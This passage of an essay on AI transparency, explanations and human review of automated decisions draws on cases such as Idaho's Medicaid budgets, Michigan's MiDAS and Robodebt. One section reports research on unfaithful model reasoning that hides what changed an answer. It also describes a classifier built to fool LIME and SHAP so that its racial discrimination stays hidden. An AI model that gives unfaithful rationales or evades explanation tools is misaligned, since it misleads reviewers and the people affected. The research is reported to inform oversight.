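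Plainer writing would fix some of this, but not where the law requires the wrong information. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem the specification gap. The paper examines laws that make AI developers describe their training data, and compares each aim of those laws with the least information that would achieve it. A woman who wants to know whether a developer trained a model on her records would need some way to query the dataset, but the laws give her only a general statement that the data include personal information. An auditor who wants to know whether the data represent the population needs a large random sample or the whole dataset, but gets a summary. Even a representative dataset would not show whether the finished model is biased, because later training choices can add or remove bias.

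### When nobody has to respond

Shen and colleagues find three fallacies in these laws, the first of which is the specification gap. Another, the enforcement gap, comes from assuming that companies will disclose accurately because a statute requires it. Many proposals about AI are modeled on food labels, which are a discouraging precedent. When the US Food and Drug Administration sampled products in 1994, the labels on 48% of them misstated vitamin A and C content. The agency later gave up random sampling, and between 1998 and 2008 it obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels. California's law on training data doesn't name an agency to enforce it.

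The impact gap remains even after a company publishes accurate information, because readers may not understand it or may have no alternative. If every capable model is trained on much the same data scraped from the internet, a customer who objects to that data cannot avoid it by switching models. A company may also respond by changing its paperwork but not its practices. Shen and colleagues draw much of their evidence from other industries, and they are writing about training data rather than decisions about individuals.

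New York's hiring law, though, has both problems. The notice must tell candidates that they can request an alternative selection process, but the employer need not provide one unless another law requires it, for instance to accommodate a disability. Without an alternative, the candidate's only option is not to apply. The law also imposes no obligations when an auditor finds a disparity, as *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) points out.

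The remaining option is to complain to the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the department's enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. The comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline, and 75% never reached the department. The department had found one problem in 32 posted audits, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

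The department agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department now has a larger budget, more staff, a research and analytics division, and a commissioner who has made algorithmic decision-making an early priority. More money and better procedures may well help the department answer complaints, but it won't find the employers that have wrongly decided the law does not cover them unless it looks for them.

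### The "unreadable fog" argument

Critics combine failures like these into a general case against relying on disclosure. Set out in steps, it goes like this:

1. Disclosure protects affected people by giving them information they can act on.
2. They can act on it only if they find it, read it and understand it.
3. With most disclosures about AI, most affected people will not, because there is too much material and it is too technical and too scattered.
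4. Organisations write the disclosures, and often gain when nobody can follow them, so further duties will produce more text and little more clarity.
5. Disclosure therefore does little to protect affected people, while it lets organisations present themselves as open.

The third premise is sound for general notices, and the students' experience in New York supports it for audits. The fourth is true often enough to be a concern, but not always. Britain's register requires every organisation to use the same template and publish in the same place, which removes two easy ways of hiding things. The claim at the end about false openness is difficult to measure, but a disclosure can leave a careful reader worse informed, as DWP's register entry does if it persuades a claimant that she can take a refused advance to a tribunal.

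Defenders of disclosure usually argue that it can protect people who never read it. Very few people read company accounts, but the accounts still constrain companies because analysts and creditors read them. Journalists, researchers, regulators and lawyers could similarly use disclosures about AI to constrain the organizations that use it. Despite their criticisms, Shen and colleagues recommend designing disclosure rules with such intermediaries in mind.

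Simple arithmetic supports this reply. Suppose 5,000 people could open a document and each independently has a one in a thousand chance of doing so. On average five will open it, so the document informs almost none of them. But the chance that at least one person opens it is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99%. If the document reveals a fault that harms all 5,000, one reader may be enough to protect them, provided she understands the fault and can get it corrected for everybody.

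How much expert readers can protect people depends on what has been published. In New York, Wright and colleagues were the kind of intermediaries that defenders of disclosure have in mind, but even with 155 helpers they could not establish whether any employer that had published nothing was breaking the law. Expertise made a great difference with the published audits, in which the comptroller's staff found far more potential problems than the city's enforcers had.

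Published information also doesn't let intermediaries find errors in individual records. A journalist who studies a welfare model's documentation may discover that the model refers older claimants too often, but not that a landlord gave the wrong figure for one claimant's rent. To find that error, the claimant or her advocate needs to see her file.

### Cases in which information changed the outcome

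Idaho revealed how it calculated budgets for disability care only after a court ordered it to. The state's Medicaid programme pays for care that allows adults with developmental disabilities to live at home. Each year an assessor recorded a person's needs, and software turned the answers into a budget. When people's budgets suddenly fell by 20% or 30%, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Idaho asked how the state had arrived at the figures. In *Pitfalls of Artificial Intelligence Decisionmaking Highlighted In Idaho ACLU Case* (Stanley, 2017), the group's legal director, Richard Eppink, says officials replied that this was a trade secret. The group sued in January 2012, in *K.W. v. Armstrong*, and within a few weeks the judge ordered the state to disclose the formula.

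The plaintiffs spent about $50,000, by Eppink's estimate, on experts to analyze the formula. The US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) describes the problems that emerged. The state had started with 3,512 participants' records, but so many were wrong or incomplete that it built the tool on 733. One record gave a participant's budget as $24 million. Officials estimated that the tool set an inadequate budget for up to 15% of participants, but they had never checked the actual share. Before the state abolished its process for reconsidering the tool's figures, staff had raised 62% of the budgets after a human review. The judge held that the tool was unreliable enough to deprive people of their benefits arbitrarily, which violates the constitutional right to due process.

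The state had been sending notices all along, but they gave the new budget without saying why it had dropped, and the US District Court for the District of Idaho rejected two attempts to improve them. A service coordinator testified that most of her clients could not read the notice and that none could handle an appeal without help. Some 859 participants had no legal guardian and did not live with a close relative. The court warned that "notice and an explanation will mean little" if a disabled person has to appeal alone. It ordered the state to secure a suitable representative for each participant before confirming any cut the tool had produced.

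In the Netherlands, civil rights groups, a trade union federation and two writers sued over SyRI (System Risk Indication) and won without ever seeing its risk model. SyRI combined records from several public bodies to identify people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud, and the authorities had used it in poorer neighbourhoods. The government kept the model and its indicators secret so that fraudsters could not adapt to them. DWP gives the same reason for withholding parts of its register entry.

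In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the SyRI legislation breached the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights. The judges could not check the government's assurances, including those about whether the system might link fraud with poverty or a migrant background, and they treated this as a defect in the law. The government did not appeal. To bring the case, the claimants had needed to know only that SyRI existed and roughly what data it could use, which they could learn from the legislation.

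For *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial software that classifies faces as male or female, without waiting for its makers to disclose anything. They ran 1,270 photographs of parliamentarians through products from Microsoft, IBM and Face++. Overall accuracy was between 88% and 94%, but that hid a large gap between groups. Error rates reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women but no more than 0.8% for lighter-skinned men.

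Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test in *Actionable Auditing*, after all three companies had released new versions. Their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Software from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, misclassified 31.4% and 22.5% of darker-skinned women, respectively. This is decent evidence that naming companies prompts them to improve, but not proof, because nobody had run the earlier test on Amazon or Kairos, which may also have been improving. The new versions also came too late for anyone the old ones had already harmed.

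In the Idaho, Dutch and facial analysis cases, people did not depend on what an organisation chose to publish about itself. The Idaho plaintiffs got a court order, the Dutch judges held the secrecy against the government, and Buolamwini and Gebru produced their own data. Each case also had someone who could understand the information and someone who could make the organisation respond. The facial analysis companies faced no judge, but the audit scored them by name on the same photographs, customers and competitors could see the results, and the companies were able to fix the fault. In New York, by contrast, employers decided whether they had to publish, a bad score had no consequences, and most of the comptroller's test complaints were misrouted.

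Three well-known successes aren't enough to show how often disclosure works, and even the Idaho victory is incomplete. The state agreed to develop a new budget system in a 2016 settlement. According to ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong*, last updated in November 2025, the state still hadn't put a fair one in place, and in 2024 the court appointed a special master to speed up the work. The state also tried to keep the manual for another assessment tool secret, and lost in court again (ACLU of Idaho, 2023).

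The money came back much sooner, through an injunction that restored about $30 million a year in assistance to a class of about 4,000 people, according to the ACLU of Idaho's *Ruling Mandates Important Protections for Due Process Rights of Idahoans*. That sum, an average of $7,500 a year each, easily justified the experts' bill and the $400,000 in legal fees that the court awarded for the first four years. No lawyer could justify spending that much over one refused Universal Credit advance of £570. The claimant's best hope would be to join a group case, but she would first have to learn that a model had selected her.

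## Explanations of individual decisions

If a lender's system recommends refusing a loan, the applicant needs an explanation that gives her grounds to contest the refusal. The loan officer who reviews the recommendation needs one that helps her see when the system is wrong. Lawmakers have mostly thought about the applicant, while most experiments on explanations study people in the officer's position.

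### What the law gives the affected person

In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer known in court papers as CK. The credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had automatically assessed her as not creditworthy. When she asked how, the agency gave her a score and said it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting", yet the information it sent suggested that her credit was very good. An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that this explanation was insufficient. The agency sent nothing further, and the city authority responsible for enforcing the ruling decided that the agency had done enough.

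CK went back to court, and the case led to the leading European judgment on explanations, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). The judges held that the GDPR gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of an automated decision, because nobody can properly contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it. Even if its system is complicated, the organisation must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step does not meet this duty, because neither is concise and intelligible.

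An expert appointed by the Vienna court had wanted CK to receive much more, including the formula, the value the company gave her on each factor, and a list of scores from the surrounding year so that she could check the company's account. The Court of Justice did not adopt the expert's list. If a company believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the material to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see. The judges rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake. A credit agency can therefore no longer withhold its weighting just by calling it a secret, as SCHUFA did.

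The right can be slow to enforce. CK waited more than five years after her first victory for this ruling, and the case then returned to Vienna. The right is also limited to decisions that count as solely automated. In *Explain Yourself*, a guide by lawyers, Evans, Nance and colleagues (2025) say they know of no case that applies it more widely.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act lets people ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of a high-risk AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies when a deployer bases a decision on the system's output and the decision significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It is meant to cover decisions in which a person takes part, so a loan officer's signature does not remove it. But a lender could arguably comply by saying that a model scored the application,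 an officer considered the score, and existing debts were the main concern.

The EU postponed some provisions of its AI Act in 2026 but not Article 86, which has formally applied since August. It probably helps almost nobody yet, because the EU's exemption for high-risk systems already on the market appears to cover every credit model now in use.

American lenders have had to give reasons for much longer, whether a person or a machine made the decision. A lender that refuses credit must send an "adverse action notice" within 30 days, with either the specific reasons or a statement that the applicant may ask for them, as Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* explains. In its official interpretation, the CFPB, the federal consumer finance regulator, requires the principal reasons and says that giving more than four is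 unlikely to help. The reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered, but the lender need not say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, it can give "length of residence" as a reason without saying that the residence was too short.

The CFPB has tried to stop lenders from using complex models as an excuse for vague notices. According to its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), a lender cannot meet its duty to give specific reasons just by passing on the key factors behind an applicant's credit score. In 2023 the CFPB added that a lender which cuts someone's credit limit because of her spending probably has to be more specific than "purchasing history". The agency withdrew the 2022 circular in May 2025, according to its list of *Withdrawn Guidance*, but the duty remains in the regulation.

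### One refused loan, explained three ways

Suppose a lender calculates a score *S* for each applicant and approves anyone who reaches 470:

*S* = 500 + 2*I* − 3*D* + 4*J* − 40*M*

Here *I* is annual income in thousands of euros, *D* is the percentage of income spent on existing debts, *J* is years in the current job, and *M* is the number of missed payments in the past two years. One applicant earns €30,000, spends 30% of it on debts and has been in her job for two years. Her file also wrongly shows one missed payment, which belongs to someone with a similar name.

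| Item | Her file | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Starting points | | 500 |
| Income | €30,000 | +60 |
| Debt payments | 30% of income | −90 |
| Time in job | 2 years | +8 |
| Missed payments | 1 | −40 |
| Total | | 438 |

She is 32 points short. If the lender sends her the formula and the values it used, she can recalculate her score, notice the missed payment and work out that without it she would have scored 478 and got the loan. This is the best of the three explanations for anyone comfortable with arithmetic. The formula without her values is accurate, but she couldn't use it to find the mistake. If the lender used a model that combined hundreds of inputs through thousands of small decision trees, even a complete printout would be no use to her.

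A list of main factors is easier to read. If it includes "missed payments", she knows at once that something is wrong, because she has never missed one. But if it correctly includes "length of employment", she cannot tell whether she needs another six months or ten years.

The lender also has to choose which factors count as the main ones. American rules accept several methods. The lender may compare the points she lost on each factor with the average loss among people who only just passed, or among all applicants. Suppose she lost 90 points for debts and 40 for missed payments. People who only just passed lost 75 and 28 on average, and all applicants lost 72 and 16. Under the first method, her debts are the main reason, because she lost 15 more points than average for debts and 12 more for missed payments. Under the second, the missed payment is the main reason, because the differences are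 18 and 24. Both would make the list if there were only four factors, but with a hundred, the choice of method could leave the false record off it.

A counterfactual describes a change that would have reversed the decision, such as "If your debt payments had been 19% of your income, you would have been approved." The Court of Justice suggested in CK's case that information of this kind could be enough. It gives the applicant a definite target, and the lender doesn't have to reveal its formula. But there are usually several true counterfactuals. This applicant would also have been approved with an income of €46,000 and the same percentage going on debts, with ten years in her job, which she won't reach for another eight years, or with no missed payment. If the lender mentions only her debts, its explanation will be accurate, but she may spend a year paying them down to make up for a missed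 payment that was a stranger's.

The easiest improvement would be to print the recorded value beside each main factor. "Missed payments in the past two years: 1" would expose this error. In Europe she can request the data under the GDPR, but she has to think to ask. Neither a general notice nor any of these explanations would show her whether the lender treats women or older people worse.

### What the reviewer sees

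The loan officer has to find the few wrong recommendations among many right ones. Developers offer her several kinds of help.

A feature attribution divides the output among the inputs. One common method, SHAP, adds the inputs one at a time, measures how much each changes the output, and averages the changes over every possible order. For a simple additive formula like the lender's, each factor's attribution is its weight multiplied by its difference from the average. If applicants have 0.4 missed payments on average, the attribution for this applicant's missed payment is −40 × (1 − 0.4) = −24 points, the same 24 as in the comparison with all applicants. For an x-ray, the equivalent is usually a coloured patch over the areas that most influenced the result.

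Confidence scores estimate how likely the system is to be right. If they are well calibrated, about nine in ten of the outputs marked 90% are correct. That helps reviewers decide where to spend their time, but it doesn't show them which outputs are wrong. The score is also calculated from the data in the file, so a lender's model won't report lower confidence because a missed payment was recorded by mistake.

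Language models can explain their outputs in ordinary prose, which is the easiest kind of explanation to read. A rationale is plausible if it sounds like a good reason, and faithful if it reflects how the model actually arrived at the output. A model can give a plausible rationale that isn't faithful, because it can argue fluently for an answer regardless of what led to it.

Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's written reasoning shows what influenced its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, they added hints about the answer to multiple-choice questions and checked whether the hint appeared in the reasoning when the model switched to the hinted answer. It appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning 25% of the time and in DeepSeek R1's 39% of the time. A loan officer who read such reasoning would usually have had no sign of what changed the answer,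 though the rates may differ for newer models.

Numerical attributions can mislead too, sometimes by design. SHAP and a similar method, LIME, work by feeding a model many artificial variations on a case and measuring how its output changes. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues built a classifier that could recognise most of those artificial cases. It discriminated by race on real defendants but not on the artificial cases, so the attributions often pointed to harmless features. A developer would have to intend to deceive people to do this, but developers often supply the explanations themselves.

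### Do explanations help people reject wrong outputs?

Early experiments were discouraging. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked a total of 3,800 participants across several experiments to estimate New York apartment prices with a model's help. Some saw how the model weighted each feature, and others saw only its prediction. Seeing the weights helped people predict what a model would do if it had few features. But it also made people worse at noticing and correcting a model's large mistakes, apparently because they had too much to take in.

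In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) tested whether people and AI together could do better than either alone. Participants judged the sentiment of reviews or answered law school admission questions, with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. The AI's advice improved their results, but adding explanations did not improve them further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the advice, whether or not it was correct.

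Neither experiment used professionals doing their own jobs. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023) came closer, with a randomised study of 457 American hospital clinicians who diagnosed patients from written cases and x-rays. Without AI, they were right 73% of the time. A reasonably accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 when it came with explanations that highlighted parts of the x-rays. Deliberately biased models, such as one that tended to diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over, lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without explanations and 9.1 with them, a difference that could be due to chance. The highlighting could have revealed the bias, because it fell on parts of the image unrelated to the illness, but it didn't help most clinicians correct for it.

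Language models give longer and much more persuasive explanations than the scores and heat maps that earlier models produced. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025) found that people overestimated how accurate a model's answers were when they read its usual explanations. Longer explanations made readers more confident, even though the answers were no more accurate. Changing the wording to reflect how sure the model was made readers better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

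Doctors also follow a model's advice more closely when it comes with a well-written explanation. For *Comparison of SHAP and Clinician-Friendly Explanations* (*npj Digital Medicine*, 2025), Hur, Lee and colleagues asked 63 physicians and surgeons to make decisions about blood transfusion before and after seeing a prediction model's advice. They measured how far each doctor moved towards the advice, from 0 for ignoring it to 1 for adopting it completely. The average was 0.50 with the bare result, 0.61 with a SHAP chart, and 0.73 with the chart and an explanation in clinical language. That is a large effect on acceptance, and it helps if the advice is right, but the results are little evidence of whether the doctors would have caught bad advice.

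Two experiments with language models looked at right and wrong answers separately. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2024), Si, Goyal and colleagues had 80 online workers check factual claims. Those who read a model's explanations were about as accurate as those who used a search engine, and considerably faster. But they relied on the model too much when its explanation was wrong. Asking the model to argue both for and against each claim reduced this over-reliance, but people still did no better than with the search engine alone.

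*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 308 participants. Explanations made people rely more on a model's answers, whether those answers were correct or incorrect. People relied less on incorrect answers when the model provided sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. Readers can notice a contradiction without knowing the subject, and they can check an answer against its sources.

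People may not open the sources they are given. *Show me the evidence* (2026), which reports an experiment on AI-assisted fact-checking, notes that few participants in earlier studies inspected the evidence behind the links, even when links and explanations reduced overreliance. It also cites work in which people relied less on AI when they saw how uncertain it was. Reviewers with a queue of cases probably have even less time to check sources than participants in an experiment.

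### Checking against something else

Fok and Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* (2024) accounts well for this mixed record. It argues that a person given an explanation can outperform the AI alone only to the extent that the explanation helps them verify the AI's recommendation. Most explanations don't help with this. A list of influential words in a review still leaves the reader to judge the review, and a pricing model's weights don't show what an unusual apartment is worth.

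In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues ran five studies with 731 participants who solved mazes with the help of an AI, whose proposed route they could check by following it. Explanations reduced overreliance when they made checking the answer much easier than solving the maze, but made little difference when the maze was easy anyway. People seem to weigh the effort of checking against what they gain from it, so they will mostly not verify an explanation if that takes as long as doing the task themselves.

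Outside knowledge can help people check a model's conclusion, as can seeing how the model reached it. Evans and colleagues describe a case in which researchers were considering a model for deciding which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital. The model had learned that patients with asthma were at low risk and recommended treating them as outpatients. These patients did die less often in the data, but only because hospitals had usually sent them straight to intensive care. The researchers caught the mistake because they could read the model's rules and knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. Someone without that knowledge could have read the same rule and concluded that asthma patients were at low risk.

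A written rationale can be useful even when it is unfaithful. If a language model recommends refusing a loan and cites a missed payment on 3 March, the loan officer can check whether that payment was missed, even if something else drove the recommendation. Faithfulness matters more to an investigator who wants to know whether the system relies on race or age, because a plausible but unfaithful rationale would hide that reliance.

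In the loan example, an attribution would direct the officer to the missed payment, but an officer who has only the same credit file will find the missed payment recorded there and conclude that the system was right. The applicant has independent evidence, in the form of bank statements showing that she paid on time. The explanation is most useful if it reaches her before the refusal takes effect and her reply then reaches an officer with the power to act on it.

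## What the human reviewer is for, and when review happens

The loan officer can correct the false record only if the lender's process gives her a chance to. Organisations use "human in the loop" for very different arrangements. An officer may have to approve each refusal before it goes out, monitor refusals as they go out and stop the ones that look wrong, or see a case only after the applicant complains.

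### In the loop, on the loop and after the fact

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish these arrangements by what happens if the person does nothing. A human in the loop is "constitutive", meaning that the process cannot produce a decision without her. A human on the loop is "corrective", meaning that the system produces decisions by default, but she can prevent, change or override them.

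Suppose a reviewer receives 100 proposed refusals a day and has time to read 60. If each refusal needs her approval, the other 40 applicants wait, but if refusals go out unless she objects by the evening, 40 go out unread. An influential scale of automation puts these two arrangements on neighbouring levels, which understates the difference between them.

After-the-fact review includes audits and appeals. An auditor who reads last week's decisions can get the system changed for later applicants, but the decisions she reads have already taken effect. An appeal reopens one person's decision. Lazcoz and de Hert (2022), in *Humans in the GDPR and AIA Governance of Automated and Algorithmic Systems*, similarly describe the GDPR's right to human intervention as a right to have a person outside the loop step in on request.

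A clerk who clicks "approve" on every case without reading it is in the loop by this definition, because no decision would go out without the click. Baum and Laux agree, but they say she is not overseeing the system, because an overseer must be prepared to monitor it and in a position to intervene. They conclude that an attentive person on the loop may protect people better than an inattentive one in the loop.

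Sampling can happen before or after decisions take effect. If an agency sends out 10,000 decisions and checks 50 of them the following week, the check comes too late for the people in that batch. If the agency holds the batch until a reviewer has checked the 50, the reviewer can still stop all 10,000. Whether the sample reveals a problem depends on how common the errors are. When one decision in ten is wrong, a random sample of 50 will almost certainly include a wrong one (1 − 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 99.5%). When one in a thousand is wrong, the chance is only about 5%. Sampling is therefore a good way to find a bad rule that affects many decisions, but it is likely to miss an isolated error, such as the wrong rent in one claimant's file.

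When a radiologist and an AI system both read a mammogram, the radiologist is "in the loop" if the clinic needs both readings before it acts, and "on the loop" if the clinic acts on the AI's reading unless she objects. These terms don't specify whether her reading is independent, so Baum and Laux also ask whether she could have reached the same judgement by her own means. A radiologist with the original image could, but a surgeon who sees the tissue through an AI-generated overlay could not, and has little to check the overlay against.

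Managers may also expect the caseworker who approves each claim to notice when the whole system is going wrong, which means judging a process she is part of. Baum and Laux recommend that someone independent of her look at patterns across many cases.

Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, object to describing decision systems as having a "human in the loop". The metaphor suits remotely controlled machines, in which information flows from the sensors to a controller and instructions flow back to the motors. A benefit decision has no such return path. They argue that people use the phrase to make products sound safe, much as greenwashing makes products sound clean. They want to know what the person can see, when she can intervene, what effect her intervention has and what evidence there is of that effect. They think a claim of human involvement is probably humanwashing if the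 person has no evident effect.

These are good questions, and DWP has answered some of them about its advances model, but it has not said how many mistakes the employee corrects. The humanwashing test is a little hasty, though, because an organisation may not have measured the effect, and some reasons for involving a person would never show up in an error rate.

### What the person might be there to do

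Crootof and colleagues list nine such reasons, some more defensible than others, and specify what a person needs to correct errors, justify decisions or absorb blame. The other requirements in the table follow from the purpose of each role.

| Role | What the person is there to do | What she needs at the least |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix errors, bias and results that don't fit the circumstances | Power to change the result |
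| Resilience | Take over or stop the system when it fails | A way to stop it, and the skill to manage without it |
| Justificatory | Give reasons for the decision | Insight into how the system reached its result |
| Dignitary | Treat the affected person as a person | Time to hear her account |
| Accountability | Answer for the outcome | Real control over it, unless she is only there to take the blame |
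| Stand-in | Show that somebody has done something about the risks | Her presence |
| Friction | Slow the process down | A step that takes time |
| "Warm body" | Keep a job that a machine might replace | Her presence |
| Interface | Help people deal with the system | Access to the system and the ability to explain it |

The reviewer's corrective role includes cases where nothing is wrong with the model. For example, a system may estimate a treatment's risk assuming that the patient can have a blood transfusion if necessary. That assumption is reasonable for most people, but a doctor who knows that her patient is a Jehovah's Witness should see that the estimate doesn't apply to him.

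A review arrangement that suits one role can be useless for another. An official who understands the system and has time to talk can explain a refusal even if she has no power to change it. A reviewer who corrects hundreds of files may prevent far more hardship, but claimants have no chance to speak to her.

The roles can also conflict. Keeping doctors in the process protects their jobs, but it harms patients if the doctors introduce more errors than they correct. Crootof and colleagues point out that professionals who want to keep their jobs can easily present this motive as a concern about errors. They want legislators, or failing that the organisations themselves, to state openly which roles the human reviewer should fill.

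Dignity is the hardest of these purposes to define. One view is that a machine's decision about something important treats a person as an object, so involving a human is respectful in itself. A more modest view is that the human matters because she can consider individual circumstances and let people contest the result. Crootof and colleagues find the modest view more palatable. It is also more demanding in practice, because an official who never hears from a claimant can do little to satisfy it, even if her involvement may be enough for the first view.

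Involving a person can also make a decision look better than it is. Crootof and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which people saw legal decisions as less legitimate the more AI was involved. A person who gives reasons may therefore make a decision more acceptable to the public even if the reasons are wrong.

### Noticing an error, and being able and willing to correct it

Officials who call review a safeguard usually mean that it will catch mistakes. The central argument against relying on a bare requirement for review goes like this:

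1. Review changes a wrong outcome only if the reviewer notices the error, is able to change the outcome and is willing to do so.
2. To notice the error, she needs information, training and time.
3. To be able to act, she needs to see the case early enough and have authority over the result.
4. To be willing, she needs incentives that don't punish disagreement, and protection if her managers dislike it.
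5. A rule that merely requires a reviewer secures none of these things.
6. Such a rule therefore secures no correction.

The opening premise is nearly true by definition, but review can also help indirectly. An agency that expects review may prepare its cases more carefully, and a delay may give a claimant time to submit her bank statements. A careless reviewer may reverse a wrong decision by chance, though she will also reverse correct ones that way.

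The premises about what reviewers need are usually true. There are exceptions, since nobody needs training to doubt the Idaho record that gave one person's care budget as $24 million, and some officials will risk their careers to overrule a system. But meeting one condition can't make up for the lack of another. Extra time won't help a loan officer whose only evidence is the false credit file, and a reviewer whose software provides no way to disagree can't use it to overrule a decision, however courageous she is. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) similarly concludes that these arrangements often fail for reasons outside the reviewer's control, and warns against making her a scapegoat.

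The fifth premise is the easiest to dispute, because other rules may supply what one law leaves out. A licensed doctor brings training and professional duties to an insurer's review even if the insurance law mentions neither. Lazcoz and de Hert make a broader argument of this kind about the GDPR, which requires organisations to show that they comply. Organisations can use the GDPR's data protection impact assessments to test whether their reviewers' involvement is meaningful, and keep testing it while the system runs. The approach is promising, but it will do little unless regulators ask to see the results.

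Michigan's MiDAS system provides a rare comparison of decisions made with and without staff. From October 2013 to August 2015, it searched unemployment claims for fraud. According to Crootof and colleagues, it sent automated questionnaires to mailboxes that people often did not check, and if they did not reply, it could charge them with fraud and start taking money from their wages and tax refunds.

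The 93% error rate reported in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) was an early, partial figure. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the final figures. The agency reversed 85% of the 40,195 fraud findings that the computer had made alone, and 44% of the 22,589 that the computer had referred to an investigator. In most of the reversed cases, people had received money they weren't entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud.

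The lower figure suggests that staff prevented many false accusations, though the computer did not refer cases at random, so the investigators may have seen different kinds of claims. A process that gets 44% of its fraud findings wrong is still terrible.

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), an interim account of the staff-assisted cases, reports that in 72% of the reversals up to that point, the agency had averaged the claimant's wages over a whole quarter. Suppose a woman earns $1,300 a week for five weeks, loses her job and claims benefits for the other eight weeks of the quarter. Her employer reports $6,500 in wages, which averages $500 a week over 13 weeks, so she appears to have hidden $500 of earnings every week she claimed.

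An investigator who followed the agency's method correctly would have confirmed this finding. To clear the woman, the investigator would have had to doubt the method and get weekly figures from the employer, which the agency says was often difficult. The US Department of Labor later disallowed the practice.

### Is review without these conditions meaningless?

A reviewer who corrects nothing might still explain a decision, listen to someone or slow down a process that is moving too fast. The argument against a bare review requirement is only about securing correction, so it doesn't support critics who call such review meaningless.

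However, most of these other roles have conditions too. A reviewer cannot explain a result she doesn't understand, or fairly answer for one she had no power to change. A reviewer with two minutes per file cannot listen to anybody. A rule that only requires human review reliably creates just a job, a small delay and the appearance that somebody is in charge.

The delay that human review causes is sometimes useful. Crootof and colleagues suggest that regulators could require human approval of individual trades to reduce the risks of high-frequency trading. But few people would trust a system with their income or liberty just because a person slows it down slightly. The appearance of human control can also do harm by making it easier for governments to adopt faulty systems, as Green argues.

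### Before deployment

The earliest chance to prevent errors is before the system starts, when people decide what it may do and which rules it will apply. Baum and Laux count setting these limits as oversight, provided the people in charge revisit them once they see how the system behaves. Correcting a bad rule at this stage protects everyone it would have applied to.

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how much harm a bad rule can do. From 2015 to 2019, the government used automation to recover supposed welfare overpayments. The scheme took people's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over the fortnights in which they had worked or claimed, and compared the result with the income they had reported. Michigan made much the same mistake with quarterly wages. Staff had previously looked into such discrepancies themselves, for instance by asking employers for pay records, but under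 Robodebt recipients had to disprove the debt.

Government lawyers warned in 2014 that averaging would be unlawful without new legislation, according to the 2023 report of the royal commission into the scheme. The judge who approved a settlement in 2021 said the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. A reviewer who checked only the arithmetic in each file would usually have found no errors. A lawyer with the power to stop the scheme in 2015 could have prevented all of these debts.

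### Before a decision takes effect

A reviewer can't find an error in an applicant's file, such as a stranger's missed payment, until that person applies. The best time to catch this kind of error is after the system produces its output and before the decision takes effect. Review at this stage delays decisions, although an agency can limit the delay by reviewing only refusals.

Review is also a good time to hear from the affected person. In 15% of the reversals in Michigan's staff-assisted cases, the agency had reached the claimant and learned something new. In another 7.5%, it already had the relevant information, which had arrived after the original decision. The agency might have avoided some of those accusations by waiting a little longer or trying harder to reach people.

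### During operation

Review during operation works best when someone can step in before harm occurs. A supervisor can stop a warehouse robot that is heading the wrong way, but a car's emergency braking happens too fast for anyone to veto, so people have to set its limits in advance.

AI agents, which carry out long series of actions with little supervision, raise a similar difficulty. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent that handles dozens of emails an hour for the head of a research group. She loses most of the agent's benefit if she approves every reply, but if she only looks at general patterns afterwards, she may learn too late that it has disclosed something confidential.

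Baum and colleagues propose that she set rules in advance, including when the agent must stop and ask her, and revise them after inspecting its logs. That seems sensible for routine correspondence. But if the agent itself has to recognise when it must stop, she is relying on the same judgement she wants to check.

Periodic checks mainly protect people whose cases come later. In August 2015, after almost two years, Michigan stopped letting the computer decide fraud cases alone. People it had already accused had to wait for a separate review. The agency finished that review in August 2017 and was still refunding more than $20.8 million at the time.

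### On appeal

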